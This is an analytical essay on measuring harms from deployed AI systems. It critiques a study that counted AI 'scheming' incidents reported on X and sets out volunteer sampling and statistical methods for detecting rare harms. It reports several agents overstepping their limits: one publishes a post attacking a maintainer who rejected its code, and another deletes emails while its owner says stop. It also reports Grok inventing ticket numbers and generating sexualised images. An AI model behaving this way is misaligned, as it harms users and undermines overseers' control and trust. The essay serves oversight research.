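A cheap language model then discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant. It was instructed to keep anything doubtful, and it kept 183,420 posts, or 5.4%. These are posts that might be about scheming, although the study's summary calls them transcripts. Some contain a full conversation, and others may contain only a picture and a complaint.

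Next, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A claim without evidence could score at most 2. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that scheming-related behaviour explained better than an ordinary mistake did. The model had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

Finally, the researchers removed duplicates. Software grouped posts that described an event in similar words. It then merged groups with similar enough descriptions if they involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents, though the software may have merged some separate events or missed some duplicates.

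No incident scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that one, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package, rejected a change offered by an AI agent, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. This is good evidence because it comes from both people involved rather than from one screenshot. The maintainer wrote an account, and the agent's owner published the agent's instructions, which had not told it to behave like this.

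Most of the other incidents are weaker or less serious. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner was telling it to stop. In another, the chatbot Grok spent months making up ticket numbers and review queues for a user's suggested edits. The email case is apparently the one the AI Incident Database lists under 23 February 2026. The database added it in May at the earliest, but a search of X could have found it the same day.

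### How accurate was the scoring?

To check the model's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores, such as a 4 and a 5, so it is a poor guide to whether a post meets the cutoff of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and a cutoff of 6 would have left 182.

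The 52 posts were also unlike the rest of the collection, because the researchers had deliberately included examples of every behaviour they were looking for. Only about one in 200 of the posts that the model scored for the study reached the cutoff, so even a tiny error rate matters. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 reports, or two-fifths, would be false. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Having people read a random 200 of the 895 would give a much better idea of how many were genuine.

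### A fivefold rise in what?

The study's most widely reported finding was that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7, and posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3.

These comparisons count against some simple explanations for the increase. If X had become busier, or more people had started complaining about AI, all three numbers should have risen by similar amounts. Instead, the share of screened posts that counted as incidents roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, which is too large a change to be explained by chance.

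But the rise could have other explanations. Several new AI agents came out during those five months, including the popular OpenClaw in November, and an agent has many more opportunities to delete a file than a chatbot does. Suppose people gave agents eight times as many tasks in the last month as in the first and were just as likely to report a problem. A 4.9-fold rise in incidents would then mean that the rate per task had fallen by about 40%. If the number of tasks had only doubled, the rate would have more than doubled. We can't tell from the posts which is closer to the truth.

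People may also have become better at documenting problems. The scoring depends on evidence, so a post that only says "Claude deleted my database" adds nothing to the count, while one with a clear screenshot may add an incident. If users learned that screenshots got more attention, the count would have risen even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that they can't work out how prone models are to scheming without knowing how often models could have schemed but didn't. X has many technology workers and AI enthusiasts, so the study probably finds many faults in coding agents and few in medical advice. Confidentiality rules may prevent professional developers from posting transcripts. The researchers therefore think the problem is almost certainly larger than their data suggest. They are probably right about misbehaviour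 in general, since most people who lose a file never post about it on X.

It is less clear how much of this was scheming. The most serious losses in the study could have been simple errors. In one, a user asked a coding tool to clear a cache and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The tool may have misunderstood the request, and nothing suggests that it was trying to delete the photographs. In some other incidents, the evidence is a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Whether a loss came from scheming or error matters to the engineers who have to prevent the next one, even if it hardly matters to the person who lost the photographs.

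### What happened in July 2026

The centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets such as The News International, in *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), presented the increase as a sharp deterioration.

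The rise looks smaller in the longer series. If the 1,664 incidents run from January to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 each, June was unusually quiet, and July was about 28% above the earlier average rather than double. The original study also found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, more than in the supposed record month. The observatory may have changed its method or grouped the dates differently, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

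News coverage may also have affected the count. Several stories about misbehaving agents broke in late July, and people who had just read one might have been more likely to post their own. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye, and such stories circulate widely among them.

### Under-reporting in medicine and aviation

Safety officials in other fields have worked with incomplete reports for decades. The United States collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Both miss some of what goes wrong. Doctors are more likely to report a heart inflammation than a sore arm, and pilots may hesitate to admit mistakes, so the aviation system keeps reporters' names confidential. VAERS has an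 advantage over AI databases because officials know roughly how many people have received each vaccine and how common an illness is without it. They can therefore investigate when an illness is reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped establish that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. The raw reports could not have given the exact risk, but they helped researchers decide what to investigate.

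### Adding up individual complaints

Dai and colleagues want to do something similar for AI. They call their proposal aggregated individual reporting, and it differs from existing incident databases in focusing on a single system, such as ChatGPT or a program that takes notes for doctors. It has three components:

- **Individual reports.** Anyone affected by the system can describe a particular experience with it. This may include a user's relatives, who might notice a delusion before the user does.
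- **Aggregation.** The organisers combine the reports continuously, looking for patterns in how the system behaves.
- **Action.** The organisers decide in advance what kind of pattern will make them act, and what they will do.

The organiser could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside group. A provider can withdraw a faulty version immediately but may prefer to ignore bad news. A hospital can warn its staff and press the supplier for changes. Outsiders can only investigate further, publish what they find or go to court.

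Adding up the reports matters because a single bad experience may be a fluke, and the person who had it may not be sure it was harmful. The CFPB, an American financial regulator, runs a large public database of consumer complaints. It forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply to the customer. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling ones.

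The simplest pattern is a sudden change. If a chatbot normally gets 20 complaints a day about flattery and gets 400 the day after an update, the organisers can tell that complaints per conversation have risen without knowing how many conversations there were, because usage can't have grown twentyfold overnight. A news story could have prompted the complaints, so the organisers would read some of them and try the new version before blaming the update.

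Organisers can also use the reports to compare groups of users. Suppose 8% of a chatbot's users write in Tamil, but 30% of the complaints about wrong doses come from them. Tamil users are sending about five times as many complaints per person as everyone else. They might be more willing to complain, but if the organisers have good reason to think they are at most twice as willing, wrong doses must be at least about two and a half times as common for them. The organisers still wouldn't know whether the chatbot gives a wrong dose in one answer in a hundred or one in a million.

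In related work on bank loans, Dai and other researchers used this kind of assumption to look for groups that an algorithm treats unfairly. Their method tests the reports as they come in. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day would cause too many false alarms, because chance alone would eventually produce a striking result. A sequential test accounts for the repeated testing by setting a stricter standard.

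Other problems are hard to count until someone has read the complaints. In a study of an AI note-taker, doctors described its errors in their own words, and software grouped similar descriptions. One group concerned medicines that patients have to take on a schedule. A checklist would have included this error only if someone had thought of it in advance.

Two earlier projects suggest what outsiders could achieve. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install an extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people in non-English-speaking countries had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the project had led it to change anything. FairFare collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the results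 to organise. The data also influenced legislation.

Outside projects often run out of money. A browser extension that checked whether Uber Eats was underpaying its couriers was praised but no longer exists. Participants can also distort the results, for instance by organising false reports or by not submitting a report because the form takes too long. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system, so nobody has yet measured how serious these problems would be.

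### Are reports worthless without a denominator?

Like calls to an election hotline, complaints about AI can't be used to calculate how often problems occur, because nobody outside the provider knows how many conversations they came from. Providers still need complaints in addition to automatic monitoring.

Providers use software to screen conversations as they happen and to search the logs afterwards. But these monitors mainly find the problems engineers designed them to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

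That figure has limits. Many incidents in a cloud service are likely to be technical failures such as slow or missing answers, and monitors might be better or worse at detecting dangerous medical advice. The people who reported the incidents may have included engineers as well as customers. The figure also excludes incidents that both people and monitors missed. Still, monitors were not the first to report more than a third of the known incidents, although cloud providers have strong reasons to keep their services working.

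A single complaint can also improve the monitoring. Once someone has reported the wrong dose in Tamil, the provider knows which drug and language to search for in its logs and can count how many other people received the same answer.

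## Drawing a sample of a deployed AI system's behaviour

Outsiders can't search a provider's logs to find out how common a harmful answer is, so they need a sample. To draw one, they need an equivalent of the list of polling stations that election observers sample from.

Nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot. Park and colleagues call the range of possible inputs "effectively unbounded". But organisers can compile a long list of questions and sample from it, which shows how the system answers those questions. They can also sample from a record of past conversations, which shows what happened to the people in them. In practice there are four possible sampling frames.

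| Sampling frame | What a sample represents | Who controls the frame | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of prompts, which volunteers put to the system | The system's answers to those prompts | The organisers | Questions that nobody thought to include |
| Conversations donated by a recruited panel | The panel's own use, if software chooses the conversations | The volunteers | People who would never join a panel |
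| Outputs posted in public | What the system produces in public | The platform | All private use |
| The provider's logs | Nearly all use of the products that the logs cover | The provider | Deleted conversations and products outside the logs |

Election observers need a complete list of polling stations, a random draw from that list, no substitutions, and a report from nearly every station in the sample. Studies of AI systems have so far met only some of these conditions.

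### Asking every system the same questions

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" One broadcaster asked every question in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers.

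The broadcasters removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers after a briefing with definitions and examples. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common problems, found in 31% of answers, were with sources, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim.

The journalists rated 2,709 of the 2,760 answers, a completion rate of 98%, which matches that of the best election observers. Nobody could swap a core question for an easier one. The organisers started from searches that real people had made and kept the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. They ignored difficulty, so they weren't trying to make the assistants fail, but 30 questions chosen this way, rather than at random, don't represent all questions about the news.

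The choice of questions strongly affects the measured rate of problems. Excluding problems with sources, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the second would have produced a much lower overall rate.

The 45% average also gives each assistant equal weight. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers and the other three in 30% to 37%. If 80% of people's news questions went to ChatGPT, and Gemini and the other two shared the rest equally, about 38% of answers would have had a significant problem.

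The test conditions differed from ordinary use in two ways. The broadcasters began each prompt with a request to use their own reporting where possible, which few people would do. Many broadcasters also lifted the blocks that normally keep AI assistants off their websites. It is hard to say whether these changes made the answers better or worse.

Project teams rechecked every significant problem that a journalist had recorded. This removed false alarms but didn't find problems the journalist had missed, so it could only lower the total. On the other hand, broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and may have judged the answers harshly.

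Researchers have also used fixed prompts for health questions. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports a test of 17 chatbots with scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran the test from one American city on two days in September 2026, and they state that they did not sample any population. Their results can show which chatbots did better on the script, but not how many suicidal people received a bad answer.

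### Conversations from a panel of volunteers

Most open reporting collects reports of problems without measuring how much people used the system. Mozilla's browser extension for YouTube, RegretsReporter, avoided this by counting how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension and only 1,662 of them ever reported a video. Those who never reported anything still helped, because the videos they watched were included in the total.

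Mozilla could therefore calculate that volunteers reported 11.0 videos for every 10,000 they watched in countries where English is the main language, and 17.5 elsewhere. But it didn't know how many bad videos had gone unreported. The rate may have been higher elsewhere because YouTube recommended worse videos in other languages, or because people there were more willing to report them. Mozilla mentions cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation.

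The rate also depended on Mozilla's decisions about the data. Mozilla stopped counting the viewing of anyone who had sent no report for 56 days, which makes the rate higher. It left out two volunteers who had sent 340 reports between them, when nobody else had sent more than 65. It also deliberately let volunteers decide what a "regret" was. After reviewing a third of the reports, research assistants judged that only about 12% of reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended under YouTube's own rules.

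*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar extension for ChatGPT that collects the whole conversation, along with the user's account of what they wanted and how it went. In a two-week pilot, 26 students at an American university sent 206 reports. The researchers could use 194, because the links to the other 12 conversations had stopped working.

The students rated their satisfaction with the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet reported that about 23% had failed in some way. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and noted that about a tenth of the information was wrong, but still rated the conversation 4 out of 5. A provider that looked only at ratings would have counted that conversation as a success.

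The students chose which conversations to submit, so that 23% is not the failure rate of all their ChatGPT use. The researchers had asked for conversations worth reflecting on, whether good or bad. The figure is too high if the students left out routine successes, and too low if they left out embarrassing failures or didn't notice errors. When volunteers choose which conversations to give, the result is open reporting rather than a sample, however carefully the organisers recruited them.

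The researchers also told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations. This was a sensible way to protect them, but a group monitoring health advice would lose many of the conversations it most needs if it used the same rule.

Donated conversations show what happens after the first answer, which the EBU's single questions could not. About three in five of the students' conversations had a follow-up message, and 30% of those failed, compared with 12% of the single exchanges. Longer conversations may not cause failures, since people often write again because the first answer was bad. Still, a test that stops after one answer doesn't cover most of these students' conversations.

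*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on both donated and assigned conversations. Users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated 553 conversations. The researchers removed those that were too short or were role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145. Nobody can calculate a completion rate for the donated conversations because the total number the donors had is unknown. In a separate study, 110 people were assigned to talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. They produced 386 conversations, or 88% of the 440 expected. But researchers had set up that chatbot themselves, so the results don't describe a commercial app.

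The solution is to let software choose which conversations to record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an optional mode that automatically captures a random fraction of each volunteer's conversations. If the extension captured one conversation in 20 this way, the sample would represent all the panel's conversations in the browsers where it is installed. Comparing this sample with the conversations that volunteers picked would show how much their choices distort the measured failure rate. The extension would still miss conversations on phones, and people who join such a panel may use chatbots differently from people who would refuse.

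### Images that Grok posted in public

The closest equivalent to a sample of polling stations is a study of Grok, the chatbot on X. On 29 December 2025, Grok gained a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the images Grok posted on X over the next 11 days. It found that about 65% were sexualised and 101 were sexualised images of children, according to The New York Times (2026).

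Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in that time. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate that 3,002,712 of them were sexualised, including 23,338 of children. Those figures look far more precise than they are. The sample contained 101 images of children, so the margin of error for that estimate is about 4,500 either way.

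That margin covers only chance in which images were drawn. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and even rare mistakes matter, as in the search of X for scheming. Wrongly putting one in 500 of the other images into the category for children would add about 40 false cases.

Other counts differ mainly because they measured different things. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images over nine days, but counted only images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its own collection of more than 20,000 images. CCDH's sample can't support the word "deepfakes" in MLex's headline, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), because an image alone doesn't show whether it depicts a real person who had not agreed to it.

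CCDH's estimate covers only public posts, but Grok also has a separate app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the Internet Watch Foundation as saying that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that X restricted the feature on 14 January, but that the app reportedly kept producing undressed images of real people. A second sample of public posts might therefore have shown a great improvement while users kept making these images privately in the app. Election observers face the same difficulty when fraud moves to a station they aren't watching.

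A platform can also deny outsiders access to this sampling frame. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the research group AlgorithmWatch from studying AI-made sexual images on the platform more broadly.

Public outputs are much less useful for text, because most people who ask a chatbot about a rash don't publish the answer. Washington Post reporters analysed 93,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and read a random 500 of the 47,000 in English, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. The random draw made the 500 representative of the shared English conversations, but not of the far more numerous unshared ones.

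### Samples from a provider's logs

Providers already study their own logs. Anthropic, for example, has software called Clio that groups conversations by topic. But no independent observers appear to have drawn a random sample of a provider's logs to measure harmful behaviour.

The nearest case is a copyright lawsuit by news organisations and authors against OpenAI, in which a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It left out conversations from business and education accounts, and from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models.

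OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court refused and required the whole sample. In effect, the judges applied the observers' rule against substitution. They also decided that the limited number of conversations, the removal of personal details and an existing confidentiality order protected users well enough. OpenAI called the demand an invasion of its users' privacy. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* adds that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in its own case.

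The sample would be of little use for monitoring safety. When a judge upheld the order in January 2026, even the newest conversations were more than a year old, so they came from models that OpenAI had since replaced or changed. The plaintiffs want evidence about copyright, and OpenAI says its access controls are meant to stop them from copying anything not directly relevant to the case. Still, the case shows that a provider can prepare a large random sample of private conversations for outsiders to examine under supervision.

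Safety observers would want to check that the provider had not removed awkward conversations before sampling. The provider could number every conversation from a given month and publish the total, along with a hash of the list. After that, the observers would announce the random numbers that select the sample. The provider couldn't change the list afterwards without changing the hash.

Volunteers could then check whether the list was complete. Suppose 300 of them each look for one of their own conversations from that month, chosen at random, and 15 can't find it. The list is then missing about 5% of the volunteers' conversations, and the provider has to explain why. Some volunteers may have deleted theirs, but a gap that appeared only in conversations about suicide would be alarming.

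### A worked example: doses of medicine

Suppose a volunteer group wants to know how often a popular chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The provider won't share its logs, so the group draws its sample from a list of questions.

The unit is a short conversation of one question and one follow-up, such as "Can I take more if that doesn't work?" The conversation counts as dangerous if either answer recommends more than the maximum dose a pharmacist has written down for that question.

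The sampling frame is a list of 2,000 questions that the group collects from pharmacists, patient organisations and common internet searches. The group keeps the spelling mistakes and worries that real people include. Some of the questions are about children or people with kidney disease. Tamil speakers supply part of the list, so that it isn't just a translation of what English speakers ask. The results will describe only the chatbot's answers to these 2,000 questions, and the group has to say so.

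The group divides the test into four strata: English and Tamil, each in the free and the paid version. Versions built on the same model can differ because developers add hidden instructions. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined these instructions in 88 commercial products. One product's instructions told the model to refuse emotional topics and offer no support, while another's told it to deal with a user's distress before anything else. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. If the group also wanted to cover a health app built on the same model, the app would need its own stratum.

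Software picks 400 of the 2,000 questions at random. Volunteers ask each one in all four strata, which gives 1,600 conversations and a fair comparison between languages and versions. Each stratum has 50 volunteers, who hold eight conversations each over two weeks. The software assigns each volunteer's questions and the day for asking each one, and shows each question only when it is due.

Volunteers start a new conversation, paste in the exact words of the question and never ask the chatbot to try again. They turn off its memory and any personal instructions so that their own health doesn't affect the answers. The test therefore shows only how the chatbot answers when it has no information about the user. If a volunteer falls ill, a reserve asks the same question, just as a reserve observer goes to the same polling station. Nobody may replace a question because it is embarrassing or because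 the chatbot refused to answer it, and refusals are counted in the total as results.

The volunteer saves the whole conversation and fills in a short form:

- the date, the time and the version of the chatbot
- whether it refused to answer
- the dose it recommended, and how often to take it
- whether it advised the user to see a doctor or call for help

Two other people then read each conversation and compare the doses with the pharmacist's list, without knowing which version gave the answer or what the other reader decided. The pharmacist settles disagreements, and the group publishes how often the readers agreed. Both readers check every conversation, including those that look harmless, so they can find missed problems as well as false alarms. At three minutes per reading, the work takes 160 hours, or four hours each for 40 people.

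The results might look like this.

| Stratum | Dangerous conversations | Rate | Share of all health questions to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, free | 8 of 400 | 2% | 70% |
| English, paid | 4 of 400 | 1% | 20% |
| Tamil, free | 24 of 400 | 6% | 9% |
| Tamil, paid | 16 of 400 | 4% | 1% |

Of the 1,600 conversations, 52 were dangerous, or 3.3%. But half of them were in Tamil, compared with a tenth of the questions people actually ask. The group should multiply each stratum's rate by the share in the last column and add up the results, which gives 2.2%. The shares would have to come from the provider or from a survey of users, and either could be wrong. If the group publishes the rate for each stratum, readers can redo the sum with different shares.

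If some conversations never arrive, the group can publish the lowest and highest rates that were possible, which is more honest than guessing what the missing conversations contained. Suppose eight of the 400 free Tamil conversations were missing and 24 of the other 392 were dangerous. The rate would be 6% if all eight were harmless and 8% if all eight were dangerous.

The group registers its method before the test and sends any very dangerous answer to the provider at once. Afterwards it publishes the rates, the completion rate and the 400 questions it used, and keeps the other 1,600 secret for later tests. A suitable headline would be "Free Tamil version recommended an unsafe dose in 6% of test conversations in March".

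### Protecting the volunteers

Scripted questions avoid most privacy problems because nobody has to reveal an illness. But the group also needs to know whether its questions resemble what people really ask, which would require seeing some real conversations from a panel.

Removing names from donated conversations is not enough to protect privacy. The Washington Post found a shared conversation in which a user asked for help drafting a complaint to the police, and its details could easily have identified the user. Conversations also contain facts about other people. For example, a woman may donate a conversation about her father's heart pills without his consent.

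MonitrLLM gives each volunteer a random code instead of an account, and lets volunteers see and delete their submissions at any time. A panel that samples conversations at random would also have to let volunteers withhold a conversation the software picked. The group running the panel can allow this as long as it counts the refusals. If the software selects 1,000 conversations and volunteers withhold 150, the completion rate is 85%, and the withheld conversations are probably the most sensitive.

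Volunteers could instead keep the text to themselves and answer the factual questions on the form, such as which drug the chatbot recommended and at what dose. The group would lose fewer conversations about the most private matters this way, but nobody else could check the answers, so it should report them separately.

### When the model changes halfway through

A provider can update a chatbot at any time, whereas polling stations keep the same rules all day. Suppose an update arrives after the first week of the test. In the free Tamil version, 20 of the 200 conversations before the update were dangerous, compared with 4 of the 200 after it. The overall rate of 6% doesn't describe the chatbot before the update, when the rate was 10%, or after it, when the rate was 2%.

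Because the software spread the questions randomly over the two weeks, each half is still a random sample of the list. The group can report the two rates separately, with a wider margin of error for each. If volunteers had asked all the English questions in the first week and all the Tamil ones in the second, the group could not have separated the effect of the update from the difference between the languages.

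Providers don't always announce updates, and they may give a new version to some users before others. Volunteers should therefore record the version name each time and repeat a few fixed prompts every day to catch unannounced changes.

A test soon goes out of date even if no update interrupts it. The EBU's broadcasters collected answers in late May and early June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. By the time the report came out in October, the free version ran on GPT-5. The EBU has since been looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

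A volunteer group could do this by holding about 30 conversations a day all year instead of 1,600 in two weeks. Each day's figure would be very uncertain, but the group could combine results from the days between one update and the next. A group that tested only in the first week of each month would have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was released and withdrawn in late April 2025.

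## How rare a harm a volunteer network can detect

Polling-station problems often affect several stations in a hundred, so a sample of 1,500 contains dozens of cases. A group that holds 30 conversations a day with a chatbot has about 11,000 after a year, which is enough to measure an error in 2% of answers. But some of the most serious harms are much rarer. A chatbot might help a suicidal user plan their death in only one conversation in a million, which would still be about 1,000 times a day if it has a billion conversations daily.

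Suppose a much larger network has 10,000 volunteers, and software picks five of each person's conversations at random. That gives 50,000 conversations.

### The chance of seeing one case

If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of missing it in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with reruns of a prompt. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the network's chance is above 99%. For one in a million, it is about 5%.

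If the volunteers find no cases, they can still work out how common the harm could be. The upper limit is the rate at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

If volunteers find no cases in 50,000 conversations, the limit is 6 in 100,000. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that result would be consistent with up to 60,000 cases daily. According to NDI, quick-count organisers usually design their samples for 99% confidence because a wrong result can do serious damage. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to about 9 in 100,000.

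A volunteer network could detect some harms at the rates already measured. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used AI graders to check replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had given in ChatGPT. Per 100,000 replies, they found 322 with fabricated facts and 3.7 that broke the rules on self-harm. At those rates, volunteers checking 50,000 replies would expect to find about 161 with fabricated facts and about two that broke the self-harm rules. Two cases would show that the problem exists, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per 100,000.

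A harm that nobody has thought of is harder to find, because one odd reply may not attract attention. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 replies, they could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, a rate roughly seven times the limit that the 3/*n* rule gives.

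### Five real cases and 500 false alarms

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the network's sample contains about five cases. If readers catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, they will flag four or five real cases and about 500 harmless conversations. A group that counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of about 1%, a hundred times too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

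A second reader who checks only the flagged conversations adds little work and helps a great deal. If this person has the same error rates as the first, about four of the five real cases will remain after both rounds, along with about five false ones.

This calculation assumes that the two readers make independent mistakes. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to play along with a paranoid character. A reader who sees only part of the exchange may think the chatbot is encouraging a real delusion, and the second reader may make the same mistake. If the second reader confirms 30% of the first reader's false alarms instead of 1%, 150 false cases will remain alongside the four real ones.

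Expert readers wouldn't fully solve the problem of false alarms. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when judging ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. A false-alarm rate of 1% is plausible for checking a dose against a list, but optimistic for judging whether a reply encouraged a delusion.

### Readers miss what they rarely see

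Readers may also catch far fewer than 90% of cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people search pictures for a target, the share of targets they miss can rise from 10% to 30–40% just because targets become rarer. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency. The experiments did not test people reading transcripts, but a volunteer who has read 3,000 harmless conversations could easily become less attentive.

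Organisers can plant known cases among the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a T and pointed out the T afterwards. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planted overdose cases might not help volunteers notice cases of delusion.

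Planted cases also show what share of cases the readers miss. If readers catch only 70% of the planted cases, finding no real cases in 50,000 conversations gives an upper limit on the rate of harm of 3 / (0.7 × 50,000), or about 9 in 100,000. The limit would be 6 in 100,000 if readers caught every case.

### Five conversations from one person

One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, much as votes from one polling station do. If each volunteer gives *m* conversations and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective number is

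*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If each volunteer has five conversations, and the correlation between a volunteer's conversations is 0.1, the network's 50,000 conversations provide about as much information as 36,000 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm's rate after finding no cases then rises to about 8 in 100,000 conversations.

Collecting more conversations from the same volunteers helps little. If each volunteer gave 50, the network would have 500,000 conversations but an effective sample size of only about 85,000. Collecting one conversation from each of 50,000 people would avoid this loss.

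The correlation depends on the harm. A wrong dose could reach anyone who asks about the drug, while a delusion may come up in the same person's conversations for weeks. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10,000 volunteers were typical users, that would be seven people. The network could learn how the chatbot treats people in this state only from those seven, and people in a crisis may be among the least likely to volunteer.

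### Taking more conversations from risky topics

Harm is often concentrated in a few subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025 for the risk that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. It rated this risk as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

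Volunteers could therefore oversample the risky topics and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 10% of conversations are about such topics, and a grave harm occurs in 100 per million of these and one per million of the others. A simple random sample of 50,000 conversations has about a 42% chance of including a case. If the network instead takes 40,000 conversations from the risky topics and 10,000 from the rest, it can expect four cases and has a 98% chance of at least one.

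With the same weighting as in the drug-dose test, four cases in the risky group give an overall rate of 0.1 × 4/40,000, or 10 per million.

This approach leaves the organisers much less certain about everything else. One unexpected case among the other 10,000 conversations would add 90 per million to the estimate. If the volunteers find none, the harm could still occur in up to 300 per million of those conversations. The organisers also need software that can sort conversations by topic before anyone reads them.

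### Letting software read first

Software can search far more conversations than volunteers can read. Sharma and colleagues had a cheap model discard irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rate the rest. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. The second found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level separates moderate from severe, so the 0.076% is approximate.

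Volunteers could run a similar screen on their own devices. Searching 300 conversations from each of the 10,000 volunteers would cover 3 million conversations. If the screen flagged 90% of real cases for human review, it would have about a 93% chance of flagging at least one case of a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, people would have 30,000 to read.

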